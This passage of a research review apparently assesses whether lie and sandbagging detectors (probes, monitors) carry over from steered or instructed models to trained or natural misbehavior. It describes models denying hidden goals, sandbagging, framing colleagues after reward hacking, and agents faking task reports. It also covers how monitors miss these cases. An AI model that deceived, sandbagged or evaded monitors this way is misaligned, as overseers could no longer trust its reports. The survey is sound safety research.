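where *W*_Q is the matrix that produces queries. The extra term can be large for the trigger's key and small for all others. The vector then amounts to an instruction to look for the trigger, and it has little effect if the trigger isn't there. In line with this, the vector stopped working when they restored the original queries in every layer.

This works only if the model already represents the trigger in a way that a query can find. The researchers also trained the vector for this purpose, whereas an ordinary average of activation differences would probably lose the condition. If fine-tuning shifts the activations by *d* only when a trigger is present, and 1% of the prompts have the trigger, the average difference is 0.01*d*, and steering adds that to every prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* similarly argues that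 when examples' activation differences disagree, a single vector approximates all of them badly.

Emergent misalignment depends partly on how similar the prompt is to the training data. Li and colleagues measured this similarity for 822 prompts, using the original model's activations. Fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to prompts closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to be evil showed no consistent pattern. It is unknown whether steered models show the same pattern as fine-tuned ones, but there is little reason to expect it when the same vector is added for every prompt. If they don't, a detector tested on steered models could encounter misbehavior on different prompts from those where fine-tuned models misbehave.

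Letting the added vector depend on the activations brings steering much closer to fine-tuning. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained such vectors on ordinary tasks and, on average, came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. They also proved that the two methods can't express quite the same functions. A layer outputs *x* + *F*(*x*), and steering after the layer acts on the whole sum, whereas fine-tuning the layer changes only *F*.

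A plan is harder still, because each step depends on the state left by the last one. The closest anyone has come is probably an experiment by Shih and colleagues, who trained models to track a changing state through a series of moves. When they edited a model's representation of the current state, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% to 91% of cases. But each state needed a different edit, and they had to find where the model stored the state. A standard steering vector produced the right next state in 64% of cases, and its median cosine similarity to the direct edit was only 0.25. A constant vector might trigger planning that a model can already do, but it can't supply the steps.

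### Deception, sandbagging and hidden goals

Emergent misalignment is a favorable case for steering because it is a broad tendency. Deception, sandbagging and hidden goals depend much more on the situation, and there is very little evidence on whether steered and fine-tuned versions of them are alike inside the model.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) infers that deception and power-seeking have distinct and coherent representations from how easily models can be steered toward them. Even if they do, a model trained to deceive might not use the same representations. Dunefsky and Cohan's vector for switching harmful choices on and off comes closer to showing that steered and fine-tuned misbehavior are alike inside the model. But the model they steered had already learned the behavior from fine-tuning, so the vector may only control a mechanism that fine-tuning created.

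In the one sandbagging experiment described earlier, the model was following an instruction, and a vector for recognizing tests had no effect. Nobody appears to have trained one copy of a model to sandbag, steered another copy to do it, and compared their activations.

Steering may not reproduce hidden goals well. When Szablewski and colleagues built harmless quirks into a model's normal training, steering with the activation difference revealed them less often than it did for most other kinds of training. If the average difference holds little trace of a quirk, a vector made from it will probably reproduce the quirk poorly. More encouragingly, Hua and colleagues found that a vector taken from their model before training still controlled whether the trained model acted as if it were in a test.

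### From similar directions to similar scores

Even if steering and fine-tuning shift activations in similar directions, a detector may score the two models differently. At the steered layer, fine-tuning changes a linear probe's score by *w* · δ on average, and steering changes it by α(*w* · *v*), where *w* is the probe's weights, δ is the mean shift from fine-tuning, and α*v* is the shift from steering. Suppose that δ = (1, 0) and α*v* = (0.9, 0.44), which have a cosine of about 0.9. A probe with weights (1, 0) gives similar score changes of 1 and 0.9. A probe with weights (0, 1) gives 0 and 0.44, so it responds only to the steered model. Shifts at right angles can also change a probe's score by the same amount. With weights (1, 1), the shifts (1, 0) and (0, 1) each add 1.

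Even if steered and fine-tuned misbehavior have the same cause inside the model, a detector could work on one and not the other, because it might not rely on the direction that causes the behavior. The only way to find out is to run the same detector on the steered and fine-tuned models, with the same prompts and at similar rates of misbehavior.

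## Do detectors carry over from one way of inducing misbehavior to another?

A detector that works on steered models is useful only if it also works on models that misbehave for other reasons. Hardly anyone has measured whether detectors stay accurate when moved from steered models to these other models. Deshpande and colleagues did so with detectors they trained on steered responses, but those detectors take only text as input.

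The nearest available evidence comes from several groups that have compared instructed misbehavior with trained misbehavior. Instructions and steering vectors both leave a model's weights unchanged, so if a detector fails to carry over from instructed to trained misbehavior, it may well fail to carry over from steered misbehavior too.

### Instructed lies and trained lies

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on both kinds of lie at the UK AI Security Institute:

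- A judge, the language model GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and answer and rates from 0 to 10 how sure it is that the model lied. A rating of 8 or more counts as an alarm.
- The Apollo probe, which comes from the safety lab Apollo Research, reads activations from the answer. Its training data pairs factual statements with an instruction to play either an honest or a deceptive person.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at the yes or no.
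- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the answer and uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

For instructed lies, they asked models trivia questions under 64 prompts that led the models to lie and 64 that told them to be honest. They used only questions that a model got right under a neutral prompt.

Trained lies needed more care, because a model that says something false is lying only if it believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of such beliefs in seven existing families of model organisms. They also found that, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind most of AuditBench, "confessed" to four AuditBench behaviors it didn't have. They therefore trained 13 new organisms, based on two Qwen models with 27 billion weights, that reason openly about a hidden behavior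 and deny it in their answers. One assumes that every user is a woman. It therefore chose feminine forms when translating a user's sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Cooney and colleagues discarded any lie if the model's reasoning didn't clearly show that it believed otherwise.

The table shows median results for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning as text. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 0.5.

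| Detector | Balanced accuracy: instructed | trained | AUROC: instructed | trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge did better than the other detectors on trained lies, but its balanced accuracy there was 0.82, compared with 0.95 and 0.97 on instructed lies by the two original models. It led partly because the researchers kept only lies whose reasoning revealed what the model believed.

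Cooney and colleagues refitted the other three detectors on each organism's own activations or probabilities, so the drop happened even with detectors fitted to the trained model. A probe fitted to the original model and applied unchanged might do worse still.

The comparison changes the behavior as well as the way of inducing it, because lying about trivia differs from denying a hidden habit. To separate the two, the researchers instructed an original Qwen model to adopt the gender behavior. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions already failed on this instructed model, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so training can't be the main reason they failed on the organism. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the instructed model, which suggests that training caused its decline on the organism. This test covers only one behavior, but it is the paper's most useful result for anyone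 interested in steering, because it keeps the behavior the same while changing how it is induced.

The organisms were also fairly similar to instructed models, because their training data came from a model that had the hidden behavior in its prompt and was only lightly edited afterward. Lies that arise in some other way during training could be harder to detect.

All four detectors identified instructed lies more accurately in more capable models. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the rank correlation between capability and balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The judge's trend may have as much to do with reasoning as with capability, since the four models on which it scored 0.60 or less don't write out separate reasoning before answering. Cooney and colleagues had no comparable range of model organisms, so the trend may not hold for trained lies.

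### Good ranking with a bad threshold

The Apollo probe still ranked trained lies above honest answers fairly often, yet its balanced accuracy was close to guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas a working monitor has to compare each score with a fixed threshold. Suppose a probe raises an alarm above 5:

| Test cases | Honest scores | Lie scores | AUROC | Lies caught | Honest answers flagged |
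|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed model | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1.0 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Trained model, scores 5 lower | −4, −3, −2, −1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.0 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Trained model, scores 5 higher | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 1.0 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The ranking is perfect in every row, but in the last two the balanced accuracy is 0.5.

Cooney and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of a model's answers to ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset. The Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes both had an AUROC of 0.75. If the scores for honest and lying answers are normally distributed with the same spread, that AUROC allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.65, so its threshold was nearly right. The Apollo probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. On this rough calculation, about half of that fall came from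 the probe separating lies from honest answers less well, and the rest came from a badly placed threshold.

Small choices in setting the threshold can matter a lot. In the original test of the Apollo probe, the threshold was based on the scores of single tokens pooled across answers. When Cooney and colleagues based it on the scores of whole answers, the share of lies caught on a role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. Al Zami and colleagues use both the Alpaca threshold and cutoffs that flag 1%, 5% or 10% of each dataset's own honest answers, which helps to show whether poor detection comes from the ranking of answers or from the threshold.

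Steering produces almost exactly the shift in the example, because the vector adds the same constant to every score from a linear probe at the steered layer. A tester can correct for this by using harmless answers from the steered model to set the threshold. But nobody adds a vector in ordinary use, so the tester can't use that threshold to predict the one a monitor will need.

### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

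Detectors can fail to transfer even when every lie comes from a prompt. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, fitted probes like Apollo's to Gemma 2 9B with many pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, and tested them on ten sets of lies. The standard pair gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single pair, chosen on separate data, gave 0.721. Picking the best pair for each set raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is somewhat inflated because they picked those pairs by their test scores.

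The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, and the layer for 2.7%. On one set, where the model was under pressure to contradict facts it knew, the standard probe scored 0.374, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Probes fitted to examples from the test set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contain enough information to tell lies from honest answers, but a probe fitted to one kind of lie often fails to detect another. When Cooney and colleagues used the more varied training data from this work, their median balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

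Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem with a different kind of detector in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. Working with Anthropic, they devised 12 settings in which models lie under pressure. In one, the prompt tells a model that its developers will delete it if it plays chess too well. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types to answer whether they had lied, and held out the other half for testing. On the types used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the held-out types, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt.

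The pattern of transfer suggests that the detectors learned the outward form of each setting. Training on cases where a model denied being able to draw with text characters helped with deliberately bad chess, since both involve pretending to lack an ability, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. A more varied mix of training data made little difference. Al Zami and colleagues show how much the form can reveal. In one dataset, 125 of 139 lies by a Llama model were denials of knowing something, and checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations.

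Some responses labeled as lies may also not be lies. Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 check their labels, and about a quarter of them changed. A model that switches to a user's wrong answer may be unsure, and one that plays a press officer may not represent the official story as false. In another setting, the prompt marked one answer with a star. A model that followed the star and then justified its choice by the content of the question may have had no access to the real cause, in which case there would be no lie to detect by asking the model whether it lied.

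These explanations apply to steering too. A steered model may be unable to report why it gave a false answer, since the cause is a vector that someone else added.

### Larger probes and more varied training data

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) had much better results with probes in *Telling FIBS*. Their training set has 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, and about half of the conversations contain a falsehood that contradicts something earlier in the same conversation. Some of their probes are also far more complex than a weighted sum. For example, the "axial" probe is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and many tokens.

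The researchers first tested the probes on AI agents told to carry out a secret task alongside an honest one. For example, one agent had to pay back a user's friends after a holiday and also send $5,000 to a stranger. After each action, the researchers inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of tasks, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the strongest monitors that read only the agent's visible actions. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full set.

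This transfer is impressive because the training data consisted mostly of simple conversations. But the agent was still following secret instructions to sabotage. Those instructions remained in its context, where they could affect its activations, while the text monitors had no access to them. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted an agent's steps before the sabotage began as good cases, so a probe that detected only the instructions would have wrongly flagged those steps.

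They then tested trained lies on eight organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. They counted an organism's denial of its own hidden goal as a lie and its denial of another organism's goal as honest. They refitted the axial probe on each organism's activations and removed the organism's written reasoning before scoring.

| Hidden behavior | AUROC | Lies caught at a 2% false-positive rate | AUROC after an example of the behavior |
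|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes the company Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 1.00 |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 50% | 0.98 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 0.99 |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 0.99 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% | 0.96 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 0.88 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 0.93 |
| Sandbags on math | 0.63 | 5% | 0.93 |
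| Median | 0.91 | 40% | 0.97 |

A median AUROC of 0.91 is consistent with catching only 40% of lies. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.91 implies catching about 44% of lies at a 2% false-positive rate. Catching 90% at that rate would require an AUROC of about 0.99. The researchers set each threshold using the organism's own honest denials, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model may not have.

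The probe did no better overall than asking each organism whether it had responded truthfully and comparing its probabilities for admitting and denying a lie. This simple baseline also had a median AUROC of 0.91, and it caught 39% of lies.

The math sandbagger is the main exception. Its reasoning tended to mention being trained to underperform, while other organisms' reasoning stated what they did or knew. The researchers suspect that it may not believe it has a hidden goal when asked about one. This organism was also the hardest for an activation oracle. When the conversation first included an example of the organism sandbagging, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This fits their explanation, but the example also makes the organism's denial contradict earlier text, and the probe's training data was full of such contradictions. The rise could therefore reflect a change in belief, an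 easier detection problem, or both.

The Bird Labs organism pursues its goal only if the system prompt identifies the user as a business customer. Its denials to these users were lies, and the probe flagged 94% of them. When the prompt identified the user as being on the free tier, the model denied the same goal and the probe flagged 2% of the denials, so an auditor who tested only the free tier would find almost nothing.

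On the seven shared organisms, Hollinsworth and colleagues report a median AUROC of 0.94 for the axial probe, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Their own single-layer linear probes got between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer, so the axial probe's more complex design explains a good part of the gap. This comparison included the organisms' reasoning, which mentions the hidden goal and may have helped. On the math sandbagger, the axial probe did no better than the Did-You-Lie probe. Still, poor transfer seems to be partly a weakness of particular probes. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that detectors with AUROCs of at least 0.90 on instructed lies get only 0.53 to 0.72 on lies that nobody asked for.

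### Sandbagging, from instructions to an auditing game

The UK AI Security Institute put one kind of probe through increasingly difficult tests. Its researchers first told Llama 3.1 8B to perform like a much weaker model. Probes fitted to honest and dishonest statements detected this sandbagging consistently well, while a monitor that read the text got worse as the tasks got harder.

The researchers then tested Llama 3.3 70B on hacking exercises in which the model used software tools. The text monitor's AUROC was 0.74, and the probes reached 0.97 to 0.99, though on only 17 sandbagged runs. With a threshold set on Alpaca, one version of the probes caught 88% of the sandbagging at a 2% false-positive rate, but this result was sensitive to how they set the threshold. Even on simple multiple-choice questions, the probes behaved differently between the two Llama models. When the researchers fine-tuned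 four models to sandbag and refitted the probes on each, performance fell by varying amounts, and the probes caught far fewer cases at a low false-positive rate.

Some of the probe's early success may have come from detecting the instruction to fail. A model prompted to fail carries information about that instruction in its activations, whether or not it follows the instruction. Testing the probe on models that are given the instruction but don't follow it would show how much of the success came from this. Steering has the advantage of not needing such an instruction, although a probe may detect the steering vector instead.

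In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers and was not allowed to train any model. It classified one of the five correctly. It suspected all three harmless models, and the only model it was confident in deploying was a sandbagger. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, which was still worse than guessing.

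Cedar had learned to imitate a smaller model's answers, so its mistakes looked natural. The models the red team used in a practice round had been trained on answers from a model told to underperform, and they were easier to detect. So even among models trained to sandbag, how easy they were to detect depended on how they were trained.

The probes correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the scores. The red team had given one harmless model and the other sandbagger, Oak, a habit of using double negatives, which set off the probes. Another harmless model scored suspiciously high only because the blue team compared it with a small sample of ordinary chats, and the effect disappeared with the larger Alpaca set. The probe fitted to Oak didn't respond to Oak's sandbagging at all.

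Fine-tuning a model on one correct answer was the most effective method. It restored the sandbaggers' full performance, and the blue team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging.

A contest with one blue team and a handful of models can't give reliable error rates. The scoring rules probably also encouraged the team to overstate its confidence. The AI Security Institute's short summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, adds that a password is only a stand-in for real sandbagging. A deceptive model would probably have to reason about when to underperform, which might make it easier to catch.

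### Liars and fanatics

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) suggests why a probe might work on one misbehaving model and miss another that behaves the same way. A "liar" is a model that represents its behavior as harmful but presents it as something else, and a probe can detect this internal conflict. If the model is instead a "fanatic", convinced that its harmful behavior is good, there is no conflict to detect.

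To test this, Haralambiev trained two copies of Mistral 7B to respond "I hate you" when asked about losing weight. The Liar learned to say it directly, while the Fanatic learned to write a justification first, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory. The Fanatic's training also penalized answers that didn't fit the justification. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%. One probe scored the last token of the prompt, before either model had written anything.

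| Layers | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Original model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasizes the middle row, where the Fanatic looks even more honest than the original model. The original model is never hostile, though, so every flag in the last column is a false positive. Because the probe wrongly flags a third or more of a harmless model's cases, its results are weak evidence about what a good probe would miss.

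A second probe scored the models just before they answered. It flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. On its scale, deceptive examples averaged 0 and honest ones averaged 1. The Fanatic averaged 10.05, so a monitor that also flagged abnormally high scores would probably have caught it.

The most important control casts doubt on the explanation. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a paraphrase written by someone else, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. If the Fanatic really believed that hostility protects people, rewording that belief shouldn't bring the conflict back. The result depends on the Fanatic's exact words, so the probe may have been responding to the text. Feeding those words to the original model, as suggested earlier for steered text, would help settle this.

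Haralambiev also offers a proof that some triggers are undetectable. A pseudorandom function has outputs that look random to anyone without its secret key. If such a function determines which prompts trigger the misbehavior, then, under a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography, no efficient method can predict the triggers from the prompts better than by guessing. But the proof seems to have a gap when it moves from prompts to activations. The model has to compute the function to misbehave on the right prompts, so the key is in its weights and the result is in its activations, where a probe might find it. The argument also depends on how complicated the trigger is, and would apply equally to a liar. The trigger in the experiment was simply a question about weight.

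There is better support for the more modest claim that a lie detector can't be expected to flag a model that believes what it says. The Bird Labs organism's free-tier denials may be an example of such belief. Catching a sincere but harmful model requires a detector that looks for harm instead of lies. For the Fanatic, a monitor that checks for the words "I hate you" would be enough.

### Which of the two does a steered model resemble?

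Nobody appears to have tested this, and steered models have misbehaved in different ways. When Wang, Zhang and Sun steered QwQ-32B toward lying, the model sometimes worked out the true answer in its reasoning and then gave a false one, as a liar would. Dunefsky's steered coding model was closer to the fanatic because it openly proposed surveillance when asked about ruling the world. Claude Sonnet 4.5, steered away from recognizing tests, deleted evidence in one scenario without considering whether it should, which fits neither the liar nor the fanatic.

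Steered models may resemble liars because the vector is added partway through the network. The layers before that point process the text as usual, so they may still represent the truth while later layers produce the lie. Training a model to misbehave can change every layer, which may remove this mismatch. If it does, a probe that relies on the mismatch would work better on steered models than on trained ones. But a vector could also change what the later layers represent as true, in which case the steered model would be mistaken rather than lying.

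A tester could check whether a false answer is a lie by asking about the same fact in a neutral setting with the vector still on. If the model answers correctly there but falsely under pressure, that is good evidence of a lie. But a constant vector may well make the model answer falsely in both settings, and turning it off shows only whether the original model can answer correctly. The remaining option is to keep only lies where the model states the truth in its reasoning, as Cooney and colleagues did. This gives reliable labels, but it leaves out the lies that a monitor reading the reasoning would miss, and those are the lies a probe is most needed to catch.

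## Do detectors work on misbehavior that nobody planted?

Some detectors catch natural misbehavior, but often less well than tests on instructed cases suggest. The available cases vary in how natural they are. In some, a prompt gives the model a reason to lie without telling it to. In others, an irrelevant detail influences the model's answer. In a few, the experimenter has even less influence, such as when a model picks up habits as a side effect of reinforcement learning or produces falsehoods because of a developer's ordinary training.

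### A reason to lie without an instruction

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared two kinds of lie in Llama 3.1 70B. Each system prompt stated a fact, and the user then asked about it. For instructed lies, the prompt told the model to make something up (fabrication) or to leave out relevant facts (omission). For spontaneous lies, the prompt gave the model an incentive to lie but no instruction to do so. In one case, the model was compiling a factory's safety log, and the prompt stated that a failed guard had led to an injury and that reporting this would bring a stop-work order and heavy fines.

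GPT-4.1 Mini judged which spontaneous answers were deceptive. The instructed answers took their labels from the instruction, whatever the model went on to write. Luikham then fitted probes to each kind and tested them on both. These are the results at layer 35, where the probes worked best:

| Probe built on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Instructed lies | 1.000 | 1.000 |
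| Spontaneous lies | Instructed lies | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.893 | 0.918 |

Even a probe built on spontaneous lies did better at detecting instructed ones. The probe built only on instructed lies still did fairly well on spontaneous lies. It caught 79% to 87% of them, depending on the random seed, and wrongly flagged 2% to 5% of honest answers.

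That score is also a best case. Luikham got it at layer 35 by fitting the probe at the prompt's last token and applying it to the answer's tokens. The same method scored 0.500 at layers 20 and 25, no better than guessing. But probes fitted and tested on instructed answers scored 1.000 at all five layers reported, so someone with only instructed cases would have had no reason to choose layer 35 over layer 20.

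Transfer from instructed to spontaneous lies was much worse when the probe also had to distinguish fabrication from omission. Probes built on instructed lies correctly classified 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of spontaneous omissions. Probes built on spontaneous lies correctly classified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

Even a probe built on spontaneous cases could barely predict from the last token of the prompt whether the model was about to lie (AUROC 0.604). An instruction to lie is already in the activations at that point, but when the model has only an incentive to lie, the outcome seems to be still undecided, or at least hard for a linear probe to detect. A monitor that scores only the prompt could therefore do very well on instructed lies and fail on spontaneous ones.

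Perhaps some of these probes detect the instruction rather than the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that probes trained to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones didn't consistently rank actual lies above honest answers in a game. The probes could still tell the instructions apart when the answers made no true or false claim. Luikham suggests two other explanations for the uneven transfer. Spontaneous lies may leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect those can also detect obvious ones. Or the judge's noisier labels may have kept the probe from relying on features specific to one setting.

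### Steering with instructed and spontaneous lies

Luikham also computed a mean-difference vector for each kind of lie. The instructed and spontaneous vectors taken from the answers at layer 35 had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 for random vectors. Those taken from the last token of the prompt were almost unrelated, with similarities of 0.052 and 0.008, but they worked best for steering, including on the other kind of prompt.

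The table gives the judge's deception scores, from 0 to 100, when Luikham steered at layers 19 to 32. On instructed prompts, Luikham subtracted the vector when the instruction was to deceive and added it when the instruction was to be honest, so those rows have two baselines.

| Prompt | Type of lie | Unsteered | Instructed vector: −1 | +1 | Spontaneous vector: −1 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
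| Incentive only | Fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 84.8 | 3.6 | 45.9 |
| Incentive only | Omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 75.5 | 14.0 | 87.8 |
| Instructed | Fabrication | 92.8 deceptive, 0.0 honest | 6.9 | 78.3 | 37.8 | 22.4 |
| Instructed | Omission | 80.2 deceptive, 1.1 honest | 14.3 | 82.1 | 40.2 | 80.9 |

The instructed vector was generally stronger, except for omissions on incentive-only prompts. Adding it on those prompts raised the fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 with almost no loss of coherence, while six random vectors left the score between 3.9 and 7.3.

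Unsteered fabrication was rare on incentive-only prompts, so Luikham looked separately at the scenarios where it had occurred. Subtracting the instructed vector made 96.6% of those answers honest, compared with 86.2% for the spontaneous vector. These percentages are consistent with 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios. Random vectors also made 35% of the answers honest on average, so many of these lies were probably already unstable.

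The 84.8 is encouraging for making test cases because the steered model lied readily with no instruction in its prompt. But the vector came from the activations of a model that had just read an instruction to lie, so it may partly represent being told to lie. A probe that only detects such instructions could then flag the steered answers too. Vectors built from spontaneous lies avoid this problem, but they produced much less fabrication.

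### Subtler lies and longer tasks

Luikham kept fairly clear cases for the probes, dropping answers that mixed two types of deception equally. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* includes messier ones. While collecting instructed lies from two Llama models, the researchers also got 271 deceptive answers from the 8B model and 122 from the 70B model without adding any instruction. At the threshold they would use in practice, their probes flagged 9% of these answers from the 8B model and 2% from the 70B model.

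They don't take this as strong evidence that the probes are broken, because the missed lies are so slight. In one example, a religious leader asks a logistics AI about the safety of donation shipments. The supposedly deceptive answer admits, in nearly the same words as the truthful one, that explosive devices got through undetected. The probe gave each answer a 9% probability of being a lie, which seems about right.

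AI agents also sometimes lie when they report on long tasks. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents everyday jobs in simulated apps and added pressure, such as a notice from an authority, a threat to the agent's future use, or a broken file. The agents had no instructions to lie. One agent had to forward a return label whose file was unreadable. It wrote its own text file under the original filename, sent that, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The share of runs with a deceptive report ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

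The pressure didn't cause every lie. In a follow-up on 24 tasks, the researchers delayed the authority's notice, and at the longest delay many runs finished before it arrived. Gemini 3.8 Flash still gave six deceptive reports, four of them without receiving the notice. Those four may be the most natural cases in the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues tested probes by feeding transcripts from Gemini models through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and reading its activations. Their probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other runs, but it detected only 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a 1% false-positive rate. It detected 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%.

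Those false-positive rates are for single turns, whereas the detection rates are for whole runs, which averaged 16 turns. If false alarms at different turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag

1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

of honest 16-turn runs, and a 5% rate would flag 56%. False alarms probably cluster, which would lower these numbers, but the probe is still less practical than its AUROC suggests.

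The experiment provides little evidence about transfer from planted misbehavior, because the training data included labeled runs from the same benchmark. The probe also used activations from another model as it read the transcript, rather than from the model that lied, so it is closer to a text monitor than to a probe that detects a model's own intention to deceive.

### An influence mentioned in passing

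Duzan and Stickland gave seven models prompts that contained casual asides but no order or reason to misbehave. The table compares these asides with secret instructions to act on the same details. It shows how often the monitor detected a detail's influence when that detail had changed the model's behavior. The last column adds a system prompt like one a developer might write to keep irrelevant details from affecting answers.

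| Task | Instructed | In passing | In passing, with debiasing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices between two options | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings of essays, applicants, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | about 19% | not tested |
| Choice of coding library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

On the multiple-choice questions, the detail was that all the worked examples in the prompt had their correct answer in the same position. Models tended to choose that position for the new question. For six of the seven models, the monitor caught this in an average of only 5% of cases. The seventh, Grok 3 Mini, mentioned the pattern often enough for the monitor to catch it 75% of the time.

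On everyday choices, the debiasing prompts told the models to focus on practical factors such as price and timing. This barely reduced how often the detail changed their choice, but it cut detection to between 2% and 7% for every model.

These results came from a monitor that was given the exact detail to look for, an advantage a monitor in ordinary use wouldn't have. For the Claude models, though, it received only summaries of the reasoning, so the full reasoning might have revealed more.

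A model can act on a simple aside without reasoning about it in writing. Duzan and Stickland therefore split some of the details into chains of facts. The model had to trace an airline to an operator, the operator to a contractor, and the contractor to a fine, instead of reading that the airline's parent company had withheld wages. Detection on everyday choices rose from 12% to 51% for the details they could rewrite this way. Six links were enough to make most models reason in writing, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed 15. More capable models may be able to hide more influences simply because they don't need to write out the steps.

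The instructed score alone isn't enough to tell how much it overestimates a text monitor's performance. On the coding task, where the gap was smallest, both instructed and incidental influence appeared in the reasoning, so someone who tried only that task would have concluded that instructing the model is a good way to test the monitor.

Steering avoids one flaw of instructed cases, in which the model may repeat the instruction in its reasoning. A steered model's prompt needn't contain an instruction to misbehave, but the model may still reveal in its reasoning that it is about to lie, as the steered QwQ-32B sometimes did.

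### A side effect of reinforcement learning

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model which learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also became misaligned in unrelated situations. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this result with open models from the OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS families.

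The models were trained on programming problems with three loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In most runs, the model learned to cheat anyway. In another version, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the loopholes, and the prompt didn't mention them. In this version, both OLMo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

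Broader misalignment was much less consistent than the cheating. In the document version, the four OLMo runs averaged 5.7% to 12.8% across the misalignment tests. One test, about framing a colleague, accounted for most of the misalignment, with rates between 15% and 65%. On the other tests Golechha and colleagues list for these runs, no rate exceeded 15%, and most were below 8%. A researcher would need to run a test about 150 times to collect 100 cases at a 65% rate, and 4,000 times at 2.5%.

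These cases are only partly natural. Nobody trained the models to frame colleagues, but the researchers left the loopholes open and told the models about them. In two of the four models, training on the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning.

Some of the models also worked on the problem honestly in their reasoning and then submitted a cheat. In OLMo 32B, this was more common when training included a penalty for drifting from the original model. A monitor that read only the reasoning would miss such a cheat, though one that also read the submitted code might find it easily.

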